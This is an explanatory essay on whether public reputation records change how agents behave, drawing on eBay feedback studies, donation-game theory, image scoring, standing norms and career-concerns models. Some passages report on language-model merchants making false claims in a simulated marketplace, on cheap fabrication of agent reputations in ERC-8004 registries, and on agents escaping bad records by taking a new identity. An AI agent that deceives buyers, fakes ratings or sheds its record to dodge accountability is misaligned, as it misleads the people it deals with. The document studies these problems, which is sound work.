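# Public Records of Agent Behaviour: Does a Visible Reputation Change How Agents Act?

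## What a public behaviour record is and how it could change conduct

A public behaviour record is a store of what an agent has done, or of what others have reported about it, that third parties can read before deciding how to deal with that agent. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Examples include hygiene grades in restaurant windows and the feedback pages of online sellers. People who set up these records usually hope that visibility will make agents behave better. Sometimes agents do behave better, but sometimes the record only helps customers find those who would have behaved well anyway, and sometimes nothing improves.

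A collector might find the same old postcard offered by two eBay sellers, one with 2,000 positive ratings and one negative, the other with ten positive ratings and no negative ones. Resnick and colleagues tested roughly this choice in a field experiment published in 2006, selling identical postcards through an established account and through new ones. Tadelis reports in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms* that buyers paid the established seller about 8 percent more.

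The list of ratings beside each account is its *behaviour record*, or ledger. Any number or label computed from the list is a *reputation score*. Positives minus negatives, the formula behind eBay's headline number, gives the established seller 1,999 and the newcomer 10. The share of positives gives the established seller 99.95 percent and the newcomer 100 percent, so the ranking depends on the formula. Buyers evidently gave weight to the length of the history. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) includes this in an economic model of reputation that tracks how good an agent's evaluations are and how much evidence supports them. The agent attracts more business as either increases.

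*Conditioning* means choosing how to treat an agent according to its record, such as by paying it more or refusing to deal with it. The postcard buyers did this. But we can't learn anything about sellers' conduct from the experiment, because the cards were identical and the experimenters decided which account would sell each one.

### From record to conduct

Between an entry in a ledger and a change in behaviour lie five steps:

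1. Someone records the act.
2. Other people, or other programs, read the record.
3. They treat the agent differently because of what they read.
4. The agent foresees that they will.
5. It acts differently for that reason.

If nobody records an act of cheating, the cheat loses nothing. Such gaps are common. According to Tadelis, only about 65 percent of eBay buyers left feedback in 2016. False entries can do more damage than missing ones because they lead readers to reward the wrong agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that a single feedback record costing about five cents or less is enough to fabricate a reputation in the registries that follow ERC-8004, a proposed standard for listing and rating software agents on blockchains.

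Accurate entries are useless if nobody reads them or if readers cannot tell whose they are. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, describe reputation as a loop that runs from behaviour to evaluation to new business and back to behaviour. They list eight conditions for the loop to work. The first is persistent identity, which means that ratings must attach to something that will still be there next time. Past behaviour must also predict future behaviour, because otherwise even a diligent reader is responding to noise.

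People may read a behaviour record and still treat everyone alike. For example, residents of a town with one plumber have little use for his reviews because they can't hire anyone else. A bad record then does its owner no harm, since in the model of Gatta and colleagues the value of a reputation comes entirely from the future business it attracts.

An agent can also suffer for its record without understanding why. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated marketplace whose merchants are *language-model agents*, programs that leave their decisions to a large language model. The researchers warn that such a merchant may never trace a lost sale to its own false claims, in which case it will go on as before. Conversely, an agent that wrongly believes others are reading its record will behave well for as long as the belief lasts.

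Finally, an agent may foresee the consequences and go ahead anyway. It may be unable to do better, like a seller whose only supplier ships poor goods, or it may earn more by cheating. Gatta and colleagues frame the decision as a comparison between the future income from a good reputation and the immediate gain from cheating, minus the cost of starting again. *Whitewashing*, or dropping a bad record by returning under a new identity, makes cheating more attractive, especially when new identities cost little.

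### Discipline and selection

Recording agents' conduct, reading the record and basing choices on it are enough to change who gets the business. They produce a *selection effect*, in which outcomes improve because others choose better-rated agents, even if no agent behaves differently. The *discipline effect* is the change in an agent's own conduct that comes from knowing that it is on record and that others will respond. It also requires the agent to foresee the consequences of its conduct and be willing to act on that foresight.

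A public record can improve results by moving buyers to better sellers or by making sellers more careful, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose ten sellers share 1,000 orders. Five are careful and deliver what they described 95 percent of the time, while the other five are careless and do so 75 percent of the time. Without a record, buyers choose blindly, each group gets 500 orders, and 850 parcels arrive as described. If someone publishes the delivery records and buyers shift until the careful sellers have 800 orders, 910 parcels arrive as described, although every seller is as careful as before. If the careless sellers instead expect buyers to leave and raise their rate to 87 percent before any buyer moves, the total is also 910.

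| | Orders to careful sellers | Orders to careless sellers | Careless sellers' success rate | Parcels as described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 500 | 500 | 75% | 850 |
| Selection only | 800 | 200 | 75% | 910 |
| Discipline only | 500 | 500 | 87% | 910 |
| Both | 800 | 200 | 87% | 934 |

The market average rises from 85 to 91 percent in both of the middle cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Averaging over sellers instead of orders can also mislead. If two careless sellers leave, the average seller's rate rises from 85 to 87.5 percent even though no seller has improved. To show that the record changed sellers' conduct, researchers have to follow the same sellers over time and rule out other reasons for any improvement.

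Selection cannot lift this market above 95 percent, the rate of its best existing sellers, and it has no effect when partners are assigned at random or the good sellers have no spare capacity. Discipline can exceed that limit, but it relies on selection to give sellers a reason to be careful. In the example, each careless seller drops from 100 orders to 40, and whether that loss is enough to make it careful depends on how much care costs.

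Tadelis uses the example of an Airbnb host to distinguish two problems. The host may know that the apartment is defective and not tell guests, which economists call hidden information. Or the host may skimp on cleaning between guests, which is hidden action. Past reviews help guests avoid a defective apartment even if the host never repairs it, but reviews lead to better cleaning only if the host cares about the next one.

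Yang and colleagues designed a comparison that isolates discipline, the effect of a rating on a merchant's own conduct. In one condition, a merchant's star rating falls when its false claims draw complaints, while in the other it stays high whatever the merchant writes. They count the false claims each merchant adds to its listings and call the difference between the conditions "restraint". Because they count only what the merchant writes, buyers moving between sellers cannot produce this difference.

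### The games behind the theory

Most of the theory on how strong the threat has to be comes from small games with explicit payoffs. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) labels the payoffs T, the temptation of defecting against a cooperator; R, the reward when both cooperate; P, the punishment when both defect; and S, the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone, with T > R > P > S. Defecting gives a player the higher payoff whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and receive P, though both would have preferred R. Online trade is usually a one-sided version in which the buyer has already paid and the seller has yet to ship. A buyer who foresees that the seller will be tempted not to ship does not pay.

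The *donation game* is simpler still. A donor may pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. If two players decide at the same moment whether to donate to each other, the result is a prisoner's dilemma with R = b − c, T = b, S = −c and P = 0, as *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) sets out. Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski had Swiss students play for real money in an experiment that *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes, with a cost of 2 francs and a benefit of 4. At those stakes, a player in the simultaneous version would receive:

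| | Other player donates | Other player refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Donate | 2 | −2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 0 |

Researchers who use the game to study reputation pair players so that a recipient can never repay its donor. A donor can then hope for help only from third parties who know what it did. *Indirect reciprocity* means helping those who have helped others and withholding help from those who have not.

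How much this hope matters to an agent depends on its *discount factor*, γ. This is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the agent puts on next round's payoff relative to this round's. At γ = 0.9, a franc next round is worth 90 centimes now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that γ can also stand for the probability of another round, because the arithmetic is nearly identical. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark in which language models play games of this sort, includes instructions telling the players that another round will follow with 80 percent probability, equivalent to γ = 0.8.

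*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out how large γ has to be for donating to be worthwhile. In its version of the game, players alternate between giving and receiving, always with a new partner, the game never ends, and everyone can see every past choice. If donors help anyone who has never refused, a player who donates pays c now and collects b next round, which is worth γb today. A player who refuses saves c now but gets no help from then on. Donating is therefore worthwhile when γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b. At the Swiss stakes the threshold is 0.5, and if the benefit were only 2.5 francs, it would be 0.8.

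This result depends on the history being public. Zhu and colleagues prove that when only the donor and the recipient can see the donor's choice, the only equilibrium (a pattern from which no player gains by departing alone) is for everyone to refuse, however patient they are. Cooperation also fails if the players know which round is the last. Everyone refuses in that round because there are no later rounds in which their record could matter. Refusing in the round before then carries no penalty either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even in an open-ended game, a public record does not guarantee cooperation. If all players expect refusal regardless of anyone's history, each player's best reply is to refuse.

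Visibility can also be partial. Hu and colleagues cite Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's result that indirect reciprocity can last only if the probability of knowing a recipient's reputation exceeds the ratio of the donor's cost to the recipient's benefit (c/b). With a cost of 2 and a benefit of 4, donors would need to know the recipient's reputation more than half the time.

The players in these games are all self-interested. Tadelis works through a sale in which some sellers are honest by nature, so both discipline and selection can affect the outcome. The buyer values a product at $25, the price is $15, and shipping costs the seller $5. An honest seller ships and earns $10. An opportunistic seller would rather keep the $15 and ship nothing. In a single sale, the buyer gains $10 from an honest seller and loses $15 to an opportunistic one, so buying makes sense only if the seller is at least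 60 percent likely to be honest.

Suppose there is a second sale a month later. If the buyer expects opportunists to cheat straight away, the first purchase reveals the seller's type, which helps the buyer decide whether to buy again. This information is valuable enough that a very patient buyer will risk the first purchase if the chance that the seller is honest is at least three in seven, about 43 percent. An opportunist that cheats at once makes $15 and ends the relationship. Shipping first and cheating afterwards brings $10 now and $15 next month, which is better if the seller's discount factor is at least one third, so a sufficiently patient opportunist ships in the first month. But when opportunists ship too, a clean first month no longer distinguishes them from honest sellers, and a seller with a perfect record can cheat the buyer in month two.

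### Three positions, and the records that bear on them

People who disagree about public records mostly disagree about which steps between record and conduct hold. Some hold that **records improve conduct**. Zhu and colleagues derive the condition at the theoretical core of this view. Once histories are public, good behaviour becomes the selfish choice for any agent patient enough, provided others base their actions on what they see. Evidence that the same agents behave better when others can see what they do would support this view.

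A more modest view is that **records only sort agents**. On this view, buyers and partners take reputation into account, but conduct depends mostly on skill, cost or temperament, which publicity does little to change, so careless sellers lose orders without becoming more careful.

Hu and colleagues argue that reputation does not constrain software agents. A language-model agent consists of a model, instructions, tools and stored memory, and any of these can change while the agent's name and rating stay the same. Copying an agent costs almost nothing, and the agent may not register a lost reputation as a loss. The main question is whether a penalty ever affects whatever determines the agent's next action.

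The records that have been studied differ a good deal. In laboratory experiments with people, the record is typically a list of past choices. The Swiss students, playing under pseudonyms, could see every earlier yes or no of the person they might help. Researchers often compress such a list into an image score, which rises by one for each act of help and falls by one for each refusal. *Image scoring* means judging an agent only by how often it cooperated, not by whom it refused, so refusing a known cheat lowers a donor's score as much as refusing anyone else. Language-model agents receive their records as text: past moves in *CoopEval*, messages from earlier partners in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, and a star rating in the marketplace of Yang and colleagues. Outside the laboratory, no experimenter vouches for the entries. On eBay, buyers write them. Some file-sharing networks compare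 what each user uploads with what it downloads, while systems such as EigenTrust combine local ratings into a global trust score, as *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) explains. The newest records are the ERC-8004 registries, in which software agents can rate one another. They have been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026).

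## The case that records make agents behave better

In theory, a public record can give strangers who will never meet again a reason to treat each other well, even if all of them are selfish. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated a hundred players of the donation game, each born with an image score of zero. In every generation, the program draws 125 random pairs, and one member of each pair can give up 0.1 points so that the other gains 1. Each player has a fixed threshold, k, and helps anyone whose score is at least k, so a player with k = −5 helps everybody and one with k = 6 helps nobody. Players then leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and the offspring inherit their parent's threshold.

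After 166 generations from a random starting mix, every surviving player had k = 0, which means they helped newcomers and turned away anyone who had refused help more often than given it. In runs where donors considered only their own scores and not other players', fewer than 0.1 percent of encounters ended in help.

When one offspring in a thousand took up a random threshold, cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Players who help everybody do as well as discriminating players while there is nobody to refuse, so their numbers can drift upward. When they become common, defectors spread by exploiting them, until discriminating players displace the defectors. Cooperation was also less common when a smaller share of the group could see each act. With about ten onlookers per encounter, cooperative thresholds made up 90 percent of the population over time in groups of 20, 47 percent in groups of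 50 and 18 percent in groups of 100.

Each player in this simulation keeps the same threshold for life and doesn't plan ahead. Helpful rules spread because the players who use them have more offspring. The simulation therefore shows that helping can benefit the helper when others respond to a score, but not that an agent free to choose its conduct would help. To settle that, we need to know whether helping is an equilibrium.

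### Punishment by third parties

A small community can deter cheating without records. If anyone who is refused cooperation starts refusing everyone, and their victims do the same, distrust spreads until it reaches the original cheat. A patient player who foresees this will not cheat. But distrust takes longer to reach the cheat in a larger population. Celiktemur (2011) notes in the lecture slides *Micro Theory Reading Group* that the discount factor these schemes require approaches 1 as the number of players grows. The schemes are also vulnerable to people who cheat regardless of the consequences. According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, large groups with a few such "bad apples" cannot sustain cooperation unless the players can communicate.

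The economist Michihiro Kandori proved in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the labels change in a systematic way. If an agent cheats, its next partner can see the label and punish it directly, without waiting for distrust to spread through the population.

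### What the proofs establish

Zhu and colleagues work out the conditions for the donation game with alternating roles and a new partner every round. All their proofs compare what a donor loses now by helping, c, with how much helping improves its future. Helping is worthwhile only if that improvement is at least c in today's terms. In each proof, they check whether the donor's choice can affect its future at all.

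A public record can't make agents behave better if everyone knows which round is the last. Agents are certain to refuse to cooperate in the last round, so they also refuse in the round before it, and so on back to the first, even if the whole history is public.

The proof for private acts uses the same comparison in an endless game. Only the recipient sees what the donor did, and the two never meet again. The people the donor meets later don't know about the act and can't respond to it, so the donor's future is the same either way and refusing is better by exactly c. The proof ignores the possibility that the victim's distrust could spread through other people back to the donor. This omission is harmless in the game as Zhu and colleagues define it, because a game that never ends and never repeats a pairing needs an unlimited supply of players, but it could matter in a village of thirty people.

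With public histories, the donor's choice can change what later partners do. The proof uses a strategy called *grim trigger*, in which everyone helps until somebody refuses, and from then on nobody helps anyone. A donor who helps can look forward to paying c, receiving b, paying c again, and so on. The value of that stream is

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²).

The numerator is the value of one pair of rounds, and dividing by 1 − γ² adds in all the later pairs. A donor who refuses gets zero in this round and every later one, so helping is at least as good as refusing when γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b. At the Swiss stakes, where helping costs 2 francs and gives the recipient 4, an agent with γ = 0.9 values continued cooperation at about 8.4 francs, while an agent with γ = 0.4 values it at about minus half a franc and refuses.

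The threat must also be believable. Once somebody has refused to help, a player who expects no help from anyone gains nothing by helping, so it is willing to carry out the punishment. The one-shot deviation principle, a standard result, makes it enough to check that no player can gain by departing from the strategy once and then returning to it.

Grim trigger makes a whole community suffer for one act, which is enough for an existence proof but would be a very bad way to run a market. Zhu and colleagues also describe a gentler version in which donors refuse only those who have refused before. They extend the result to gossip as well. If only the recipient sees the act but then tells everyone about it, cooperation is possible under the same condition, γ ≥ c/b. In their construction, a recipient's report never affects its own payoff, so the recipient has no reason to lie and no reason to tell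 the truth.

### A record with gaps

Real records miss things. The following worked calculation extends the condition to a record that catches each refusal with probability q. It assumes that:

- roles alternate, partners are always new and the game has no known end;
- help never appears in the record as a refusal;
- everyone reads the record and permanently stops helping an agent with a recorded refusal;
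- nobody loses their own good record by turning such an agent away.

Let V be the value of a clean record to an agent that is about to donate and will go on helping. As above, V = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²). From the next round on, the clean record brings b as a recipient and then another turn as a donor. In today's terms, this future is worth

F = γb + γ²V = γ(b − γc) / (1 − γ²).

An agent that helps pays c and keeps F for certain. An agent that refuses pays nothing and keeps F with probability 1 − q, because an unrecorded refusal leaves the record clean. If the refusal does enter the record, nobody helps the agent again and its future is worth zero. Helping is at least as good when F − c ≥ (1 − q)F, or more simply when **qF ≥ c**. The expected loss from being caught must cover the cost of helping. Substituting for F and rearranging gives

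b/c ≥ (1 − γ²(1 − q)) / (qγ).

When q = 1 this reduces to b/c ≥ 1/γ, the condition that Zhu and colleagues derived. Permanent exclusion is a severe penalty, so it is worth comparing a milder rule under which others refuse the agent once and then let it restore its record by helping. An agent that refuses then risks only one lost benefit, worth γb, and the condition becomes b/c ≥ 1/(qγ). For γ = 0.9:

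| Chance that a refusal enters the record (q) | Minimum b/c, permanent exclusion | Minimum b/c, one refusal in return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 2.22 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 11.1 |

A record can miss most refusals and still deter them if the penalty lasts. At the Swiss stakes, where b/c = 2, permanent exclusion works if the record captures at least about 19 percent of refusals, while the milder rule requires about 56 percent. As γ approaches 1, the milder condition becomes q ≥ c/b. Nowak and Sigmund derived a requirement of the same form, that the probability of knowing a recipient's score exceed c/b, from a model in which the score reflects only the last act.

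The most important assumption here is that the records contain no false entries. If honest agents sometimes get a bad mark by mistake, a rule of permanent exclusion eventually excludes them too.

### Refusing a cheat without looking like one

The calculation also assumes that agents can turn away a cheat without damaging their own records. This assumption fails under image scoring, where every refusal lowers the donor's score.

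Suppose the next donor will look only at your latest act. At the Swiss stakes with γ = 0.9, refusing saves you 2 francs today and loses you help worth 3.6 francs. Those figures are the same whether your partner has helped everyone or cheated everyone, so you should help the cheat as well. With γ = 0.4, the lost help is worth only 1.6 francs, so you should refuse both. You would be willing to treat them differently only if γb equalled c exactly, because you would then be indifferent between helping and refusing. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) make the general point in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* that a partner's image doesn't affect your future payoff, so image scoring never gives you a positive reason to treat good and bad partners differently.

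The gentler strategy of Zhu and colleagues also has this weakness if every refusal counts as a defection. In their proof for gossip, recipients report every refusal, but the proof does not check what happens when a donor with a clean record meets a known cheat. That donor would do better to help. The result can still hold, but only if the community excuses refusals of people in bad standing and lets those people recover by helping.

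That repair is essentially the idea of *standing*, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986. As *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes it, everybody starts in good standing and loses it by failing to help someone who is also in good standing. Refusing a person in bad standing does no harm. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa later compared many rules of this type and found eight, now known as the *leading eight*, that sustain cooperation robustly. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, classify them as third-order norms, because the judgement of an act takes into account the act itself, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own. The eight rules agree on five of the eight possible judgements:

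| Donor's standing | Recipient's standing | Donor's new standing after helping | Donor's new standing after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Rules differ | Good |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Rules differ | Rules differ |

The three open entries can each take two values, which gives eight rules. The entry that repairs image scoring lets a good donor refuse a bad recipient and stay good. In the Swiss example with γ = 0.9, refusing a cheat now saves 2 francs and costs nothing later, while refusing someone in good standing still costs 3.6 francs, so the donor has a definite reason to refuse cheats and help people in good standing. The third row also matters because it gives someone in bad standing a way to regain good standing.

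Standing requires much more information than a score. To judge whether Anna was right to refuse Ben, an observer must know Ben's standing at the time, which depends on whom Ben had refused and on their standing, and so on back through the community's history. Clark and colleagues doubt that most groups could track this without a central record or some physical mark on those in bad standing. A ledger of everyone's current standing would avoid this problem, since each update would need only the new act and the two stored standings. But the ledger would have to record who refused whom, and its readers would have to agree on the rule for assigning standing.

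Donors can also avoid cheats without refusing them if they can choose whom to help. In the usual model, each donor meets a random recipient and can only give or refuse. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, lets donors give to anyone in their group or to nobody. In his model, random pairing under image scoring produced cycles of cooperation and defection, whereas partner choice produced almost complete cooperation.

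### Records of an agent's own acts

Many existing records are simpler than standing requires. An eBay seller's page lists what buyers thought of the seller, but not how those buyers had behaved. It would be useful to know whether such a record can sustain cooperation.

Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, proved that it can. His players respond to a partner's record just strongly enough that the partner always does equally well by helping or refusing. At the Swiss stakes with γ = 0.9, donors could always help someone whose last act was to help, and help someone whose last act was a refusal 44 percent of the time. A refusal then saves a donor 2 francs but lowers their chance of being helped next time by 56 percentage points, a loss also worth 2 francs. Since donors do equally well either way, they have no reason to break the rule, even when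 it requires them to refuse someone who refused last time. The minimum discount factor that Celiktemur gives for these equilibria works out at c/b in the donation game, the same as with a full public history.

This indifference is a weakness, though, because a player who does equally well either way has no reason to spend effort reading the record. In *Community enforcement with observation costs*, Awaya (2014) points out that Takahashi's result fails if looking up a partner's past costs anything. Awaya restores cooperation by letting the players talk to each other.

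For a sturdier result we need a *strict* equilibrium, in which anyone who departs from the pattern is definitely worse off. Whether simple records can support one depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma scaled so that mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0, g is the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, and l is the loss from cooperating against a defector. If your record shows only your own acts, a defection does the same damage to your future whoever your partner was. You will then cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones only if you give up less by cooperating when your partner cooperates too, so g must be smaller than l. Clark and colleagues give the example of animals mobbing a predator, which is always risky but much less so when others join in.

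In the donation game, a player who helps gives up c whatever anyone else does, so g and l are equal. Celiktemur reports that, when g is at least as large as l, Takahashi found that permanent defection is the only strict equilibrium. The donation game, which most theorists have used to study reputation, is therefore on the boundary of this condition, and Clark and colleagues argue that it has hidden a distinction that matters in other games.

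Their own model adds mistakes and a turnover of players. Each player survives to the next round with probability γ, and each act of cooperation has a small probability ε of entering the record as a defection. The record is simply a count of defections. Two players cooperate if both have fewer than K, and otherwise both defect. This strategy can form a strict equilibrium with some cooperation if and only if

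g < l / (1 + l).

The threshold K has to suit the population. If it is too low, mistakes will eventually push almost every long-lived player over it. If it is too high, a player with a clean record can defect freely for a long time. The count also includes justified defections. A player who is one mark short of K and meets a bad partner is supposed to defect, even though this will ruin its record. It will do so only if a good record is not too valuable, and a good record becomes more valuable as cooperators become more common.

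This limits how many agents can cooperate. When lives are long and mistakes rare, the largest possible share of cooperators is l/(1 + l), or about 71 percent in the example that Clark and colleagues use, with g = 0.5 and l = 2.5. An earlier version of the work, *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019), finds that giving credit for good deeds does not raise this limit. But in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (2020), the same three economists show that records which depend on both players' actions can support a wider range of conduct than records of an agent's own actions alone.

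### Why universal defection remains possible

*CoopEval* proves the broadest existence result and then tests the theory on language models, as Zhu and colleagues did. The theorem applies to any game in which the players move once and at the same time. If some combination of actions would make every player better off than an equilibrium of that game, such as mutual defection, the theorem guarantees that rational players can obtain those better payoffs when they face new partners each round, see enough of each other's histories and are sufficiently likely to play again. The proof again uses grim trigger, in which everyone plays the better actions until somebody departs from them, and then everyone falls back on the original equilibrium.

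"Enough" here means the partner's past moves, the moves of the partner's past partners, and so on. With that information the cooperative pattern is *subgame perfect*, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it after any history, even one that should never occur. If the record shows only the partner's own moves, the researchers can prove only the weaker result that nobody gains by departing first. Some of the threats that keep players cooperating might then be ones nobody would want to carry out.

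Neither version rules out bad outcomes. The researchers note that even with a complete and accurate record, it is still a subgame perfect equilibrium for everyone to always defect, whatever the record shows.

Permanent defection remains stable even with more sophisticated records and norms. Clark and colleagues find that it is a strict equilibrium of their model, so a few players who start cooperating will be worse off. Wei and colleagues study groups that contribute to a common pool and find that permanent defection is stable under every social norm they consider.

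Even when everyone can see the record, cooperation is the better strategy only if enough players act on it. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, some players never help and the rest help only those who helped last time. If everyone's score is known and another round follows with probability w, the discriminating players do better once their share of the population exceeds (c/b)(2 − w)/w, where c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to the recipient. With w = 0.9 and the model's original stakes, where the benefit is ten times the cost, the threshold is 12 percent. At the Swiss stakes it is 61 percent.

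Populations that adopt the same cooperative rule can still settle at different levels of cooperation. In one of Clark and colleagues' examples, players survive each round with probability 0.8, two percent of cooperative acts are recorded as defections, and two recorded defections make a player bad. Three levels of cooperation can then sustain themselves. Populations settle at the highest if their initial records are good enough and at the lowest if they are bad enough. Wei and colleagues find a similar tipping point under some of the most successful norms for groups of three. If too many people have a bad reputation at the start, those who want to recover rarely meet anyone whose good opinion would count, and nearly everyone ends up bad.

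So a new ledger in a community where nobody trusts anybody could fail simply because everyone expects it to. None of these theorems covers how people would come to expect something better. Clark and colleagues suggest that random mutation might move a population from universal defection to cooperation, but they do not develop the argument.

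## The case that records sort agents without reforming them

The theorems on cooperation describe agents who could all behave well if they had a reason to. If sellers instead differ mainly in skill or temperament, a record still helps buyers choose, but its pressure on any one seller may be weak or wear off.

### Two explanations for the same improvement

Hidden information about sellers can lead to *adverse selection*: buyers pay a price that reflects average quality, which may be too low to keep the careful sellers in business. Hidden action leads to *moral hazard*, as with the Airbnb host who skimps on cleaning. Publishing a record may help with both, but the two explanations predict different things:

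| After a record appears | If the problem was adverse selection | If the problem was moral hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Quality from the same seller | Stays the same | Rises |
| Orders | Move to sellers who were already careful | May hardly move if all sellers improve |
| Exit | Careless sellers leave | Careless sellers can stay by taking more care |
| Timing | Gains grow as ratings accumulate | Gains can start before the first rating |
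| A seller about to retire | Same quality as before | Quality drops |

Vial and Zurita (2013), in *Reputation-driven industry dynamics*, model a competitive market in which buyers see noisy signals of what each firm has done. Firms are more likely to leave if they are inept, young or badly regarded, and some of these come back under a new name. So some of the closed accounts a researcher counts may belong to firms that are still trading.

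To tell whether public records reform sellers or only sort them, researchers need to follow the same sellers over time, including those who later quit. They also need a measure of quality other than the ratings, since buyers may become stricter or more lenient, and a comparison group of sellers without a public record. Even then, a seller might improve because reviews explained what was wrong, not because it feared losing customers. Giving some sellers the same feedback in private would separate these two causes. A few studies of online sellers follow the same accounts through a change in the rules.

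Showing that a record helps its readers is easier than showing that it changes the behaviour it describes. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, employers can refuse to pay for work and keep it anyway. *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2015) reports an audit in which working only for well-rated employers brought 40 percent higher wages. The gain came from choosing among employers as they already were. A second experiment varied employers' reputations and found that good reputations attracted work twice as fast, at the same quality. Faster recruitment gives employers a motive to pay, but neither experiment tests whether any employer acts on it.

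### Why the pressure may fade

Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) shows how a reputation can motivate someone strongly at first and hardly at all later. In its model of *career concerns*, nobody knows a new manager's talent, not even the manager. Each year's output is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Employers see only the output, and they pay in advance whatever they expect the manager to produce. Higher output makes the manager look more talented, which raises later pay, so the manager has a reason to work hard. Employers can work out how much effort to expect and subtract it when they judge talent, but the manager keeps working because doing less than expected would make them look less talented.

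It continues only while talent is in doubt. Suppose the initial uncertainty about talent is as large as the effect of luck in a single year. By year s, employers have s − 1 results to go on, and an extra unit of output in any one of them raises that year's pay by 1/s. An extra unit of effort in year t is therefore worth

γ/(t + 1) + γ²/(t + 2) + γ³/(t + 3) + …

to a manager with discount factor γ and no fixed retirement date. At γ = 0.9, this comes to 1.56 in the first year, 0.53 in the tenth and 0.23 in the thirtieth. Since a unit of effort produces one unit of output, the manager works too hard at the start and too little later, and effort eventually falls to zero. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems*, corrected some of Holmstrom's mathematics and found that the results remain qualitatively the same.

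Online ratings become harder to move in the same way. One new complaint lowers the score of the eBay newcomer with ten positive ratings from 100 percent to 91 percent, but lowers that of the established seller with 2,000 only from 99.95 percent to 99.90 percent.

Holmstrom's manager doesn't know their own talent, but a seller usually knows whether it is honest. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, study a long-lived seller who faces a new customer every round. Customers suspect that the seller may be a *committed type*, which always takes care whatever the payoff. Otherwise it is an ordinary seller that does whatever pays best. One of their examples has these payoffs, with the seller's first:

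| | Customer trusts | Customer does not trust |
|---|---|---|
| Seller is careful | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Seller is careless | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Carelessness always earns the seller one more point in the current round. A customer should trust the seller only if the seller is at least 50 percent likely to be careful. Later customers see only a public signal, such as a good or bad review, that is more often good when the seller was careful.

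Cripps and colleagues prove that, in every equilibrium, customers of an ordinary seller eventually become certain that the seller is ordinary. If they stayed unsure forever, years of reviews would have failed to separate the two types, which is possible only if customers expect an ordinary seller to act just like a committed one. Customers who expect this go on trusting the seller after a bad review. A careless round then loses the seller almost no trust and earns an extra point, so an ordinary seller will be careless repeatedly. The seller will get more bad reviews than a committed one would, and customers will work out which type they have.

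This argument depends on the reviews being noisy. If customers could see every act, a single lapse would expose the seller, and fear of exposure could keep it careful forever. The fading may also take a long time. In the same example, a sufficiently patient seller begins by being careful for many rounds in a row in every equilibrium.

Some good conduct can also continue after customers know the seller's type, because they can still reward and punish. Suppose that reviews are good 90 percent of the time after care and 30 percent of the time after carelessness, and that γ = 0.9. Customers could always trust after a good review and trust only 7 percent of the time after a bad one. Care then lowers the seller's payoff by one point today and raises its expected payoff from future trust by the same amount, so the seller is willing to be careful half the time, indefinitely. That is much less care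 than the committed type would deliver. Customers do permanently stop giving the seller the benefit of the doubt, and an ordinary seller then stops taking the extra care it took to keep it.

### When a good mechanic does bad work

A reputation can also give an agent a reason to behave worse. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) built an example in which concern for reputation destroys all the gains from trade. In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) describe it as follows. Motorists bring their cars to a mechanic one after another, and each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine. Only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair gives the motorist a gain of u, and the wrong one a loss of w, which is larger than u. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as the customer, while a bad one replaces every engine. Motorists can look up which repairs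 the mechanic has done, but not which repairs those cars needed.

If everyone knew the mechanic was good, the mechanic would always choose the right repair and motorists would always come. Now suppose there is a small chance that the mechanic is bad, and take u = 1 and w = 2. A long run of engine replacements looks suspicious, so at some point, perhaps after 100 in a row, motorists stay away.

A good mechanic has replaced 99 engines in a row, and the next customer really does need a new engine. Replacing it earns the mechanic 1 today but ends the business. An unnecessary tune-up loses 2 today but proves that the mechanic isn't the bad type, after which every later customer brings in 1. Wolitzky's lecture slides *Reputation in Markets* (2024) show that the tune-up becomes the better choice when the mechanic's patience, γ, reaches (u + w)/(2u + w), which is 0.75 for u = 1 and w = 2. At γ =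 0.9, the tune-up is worth 7 in total and the honest repair is worth 1.

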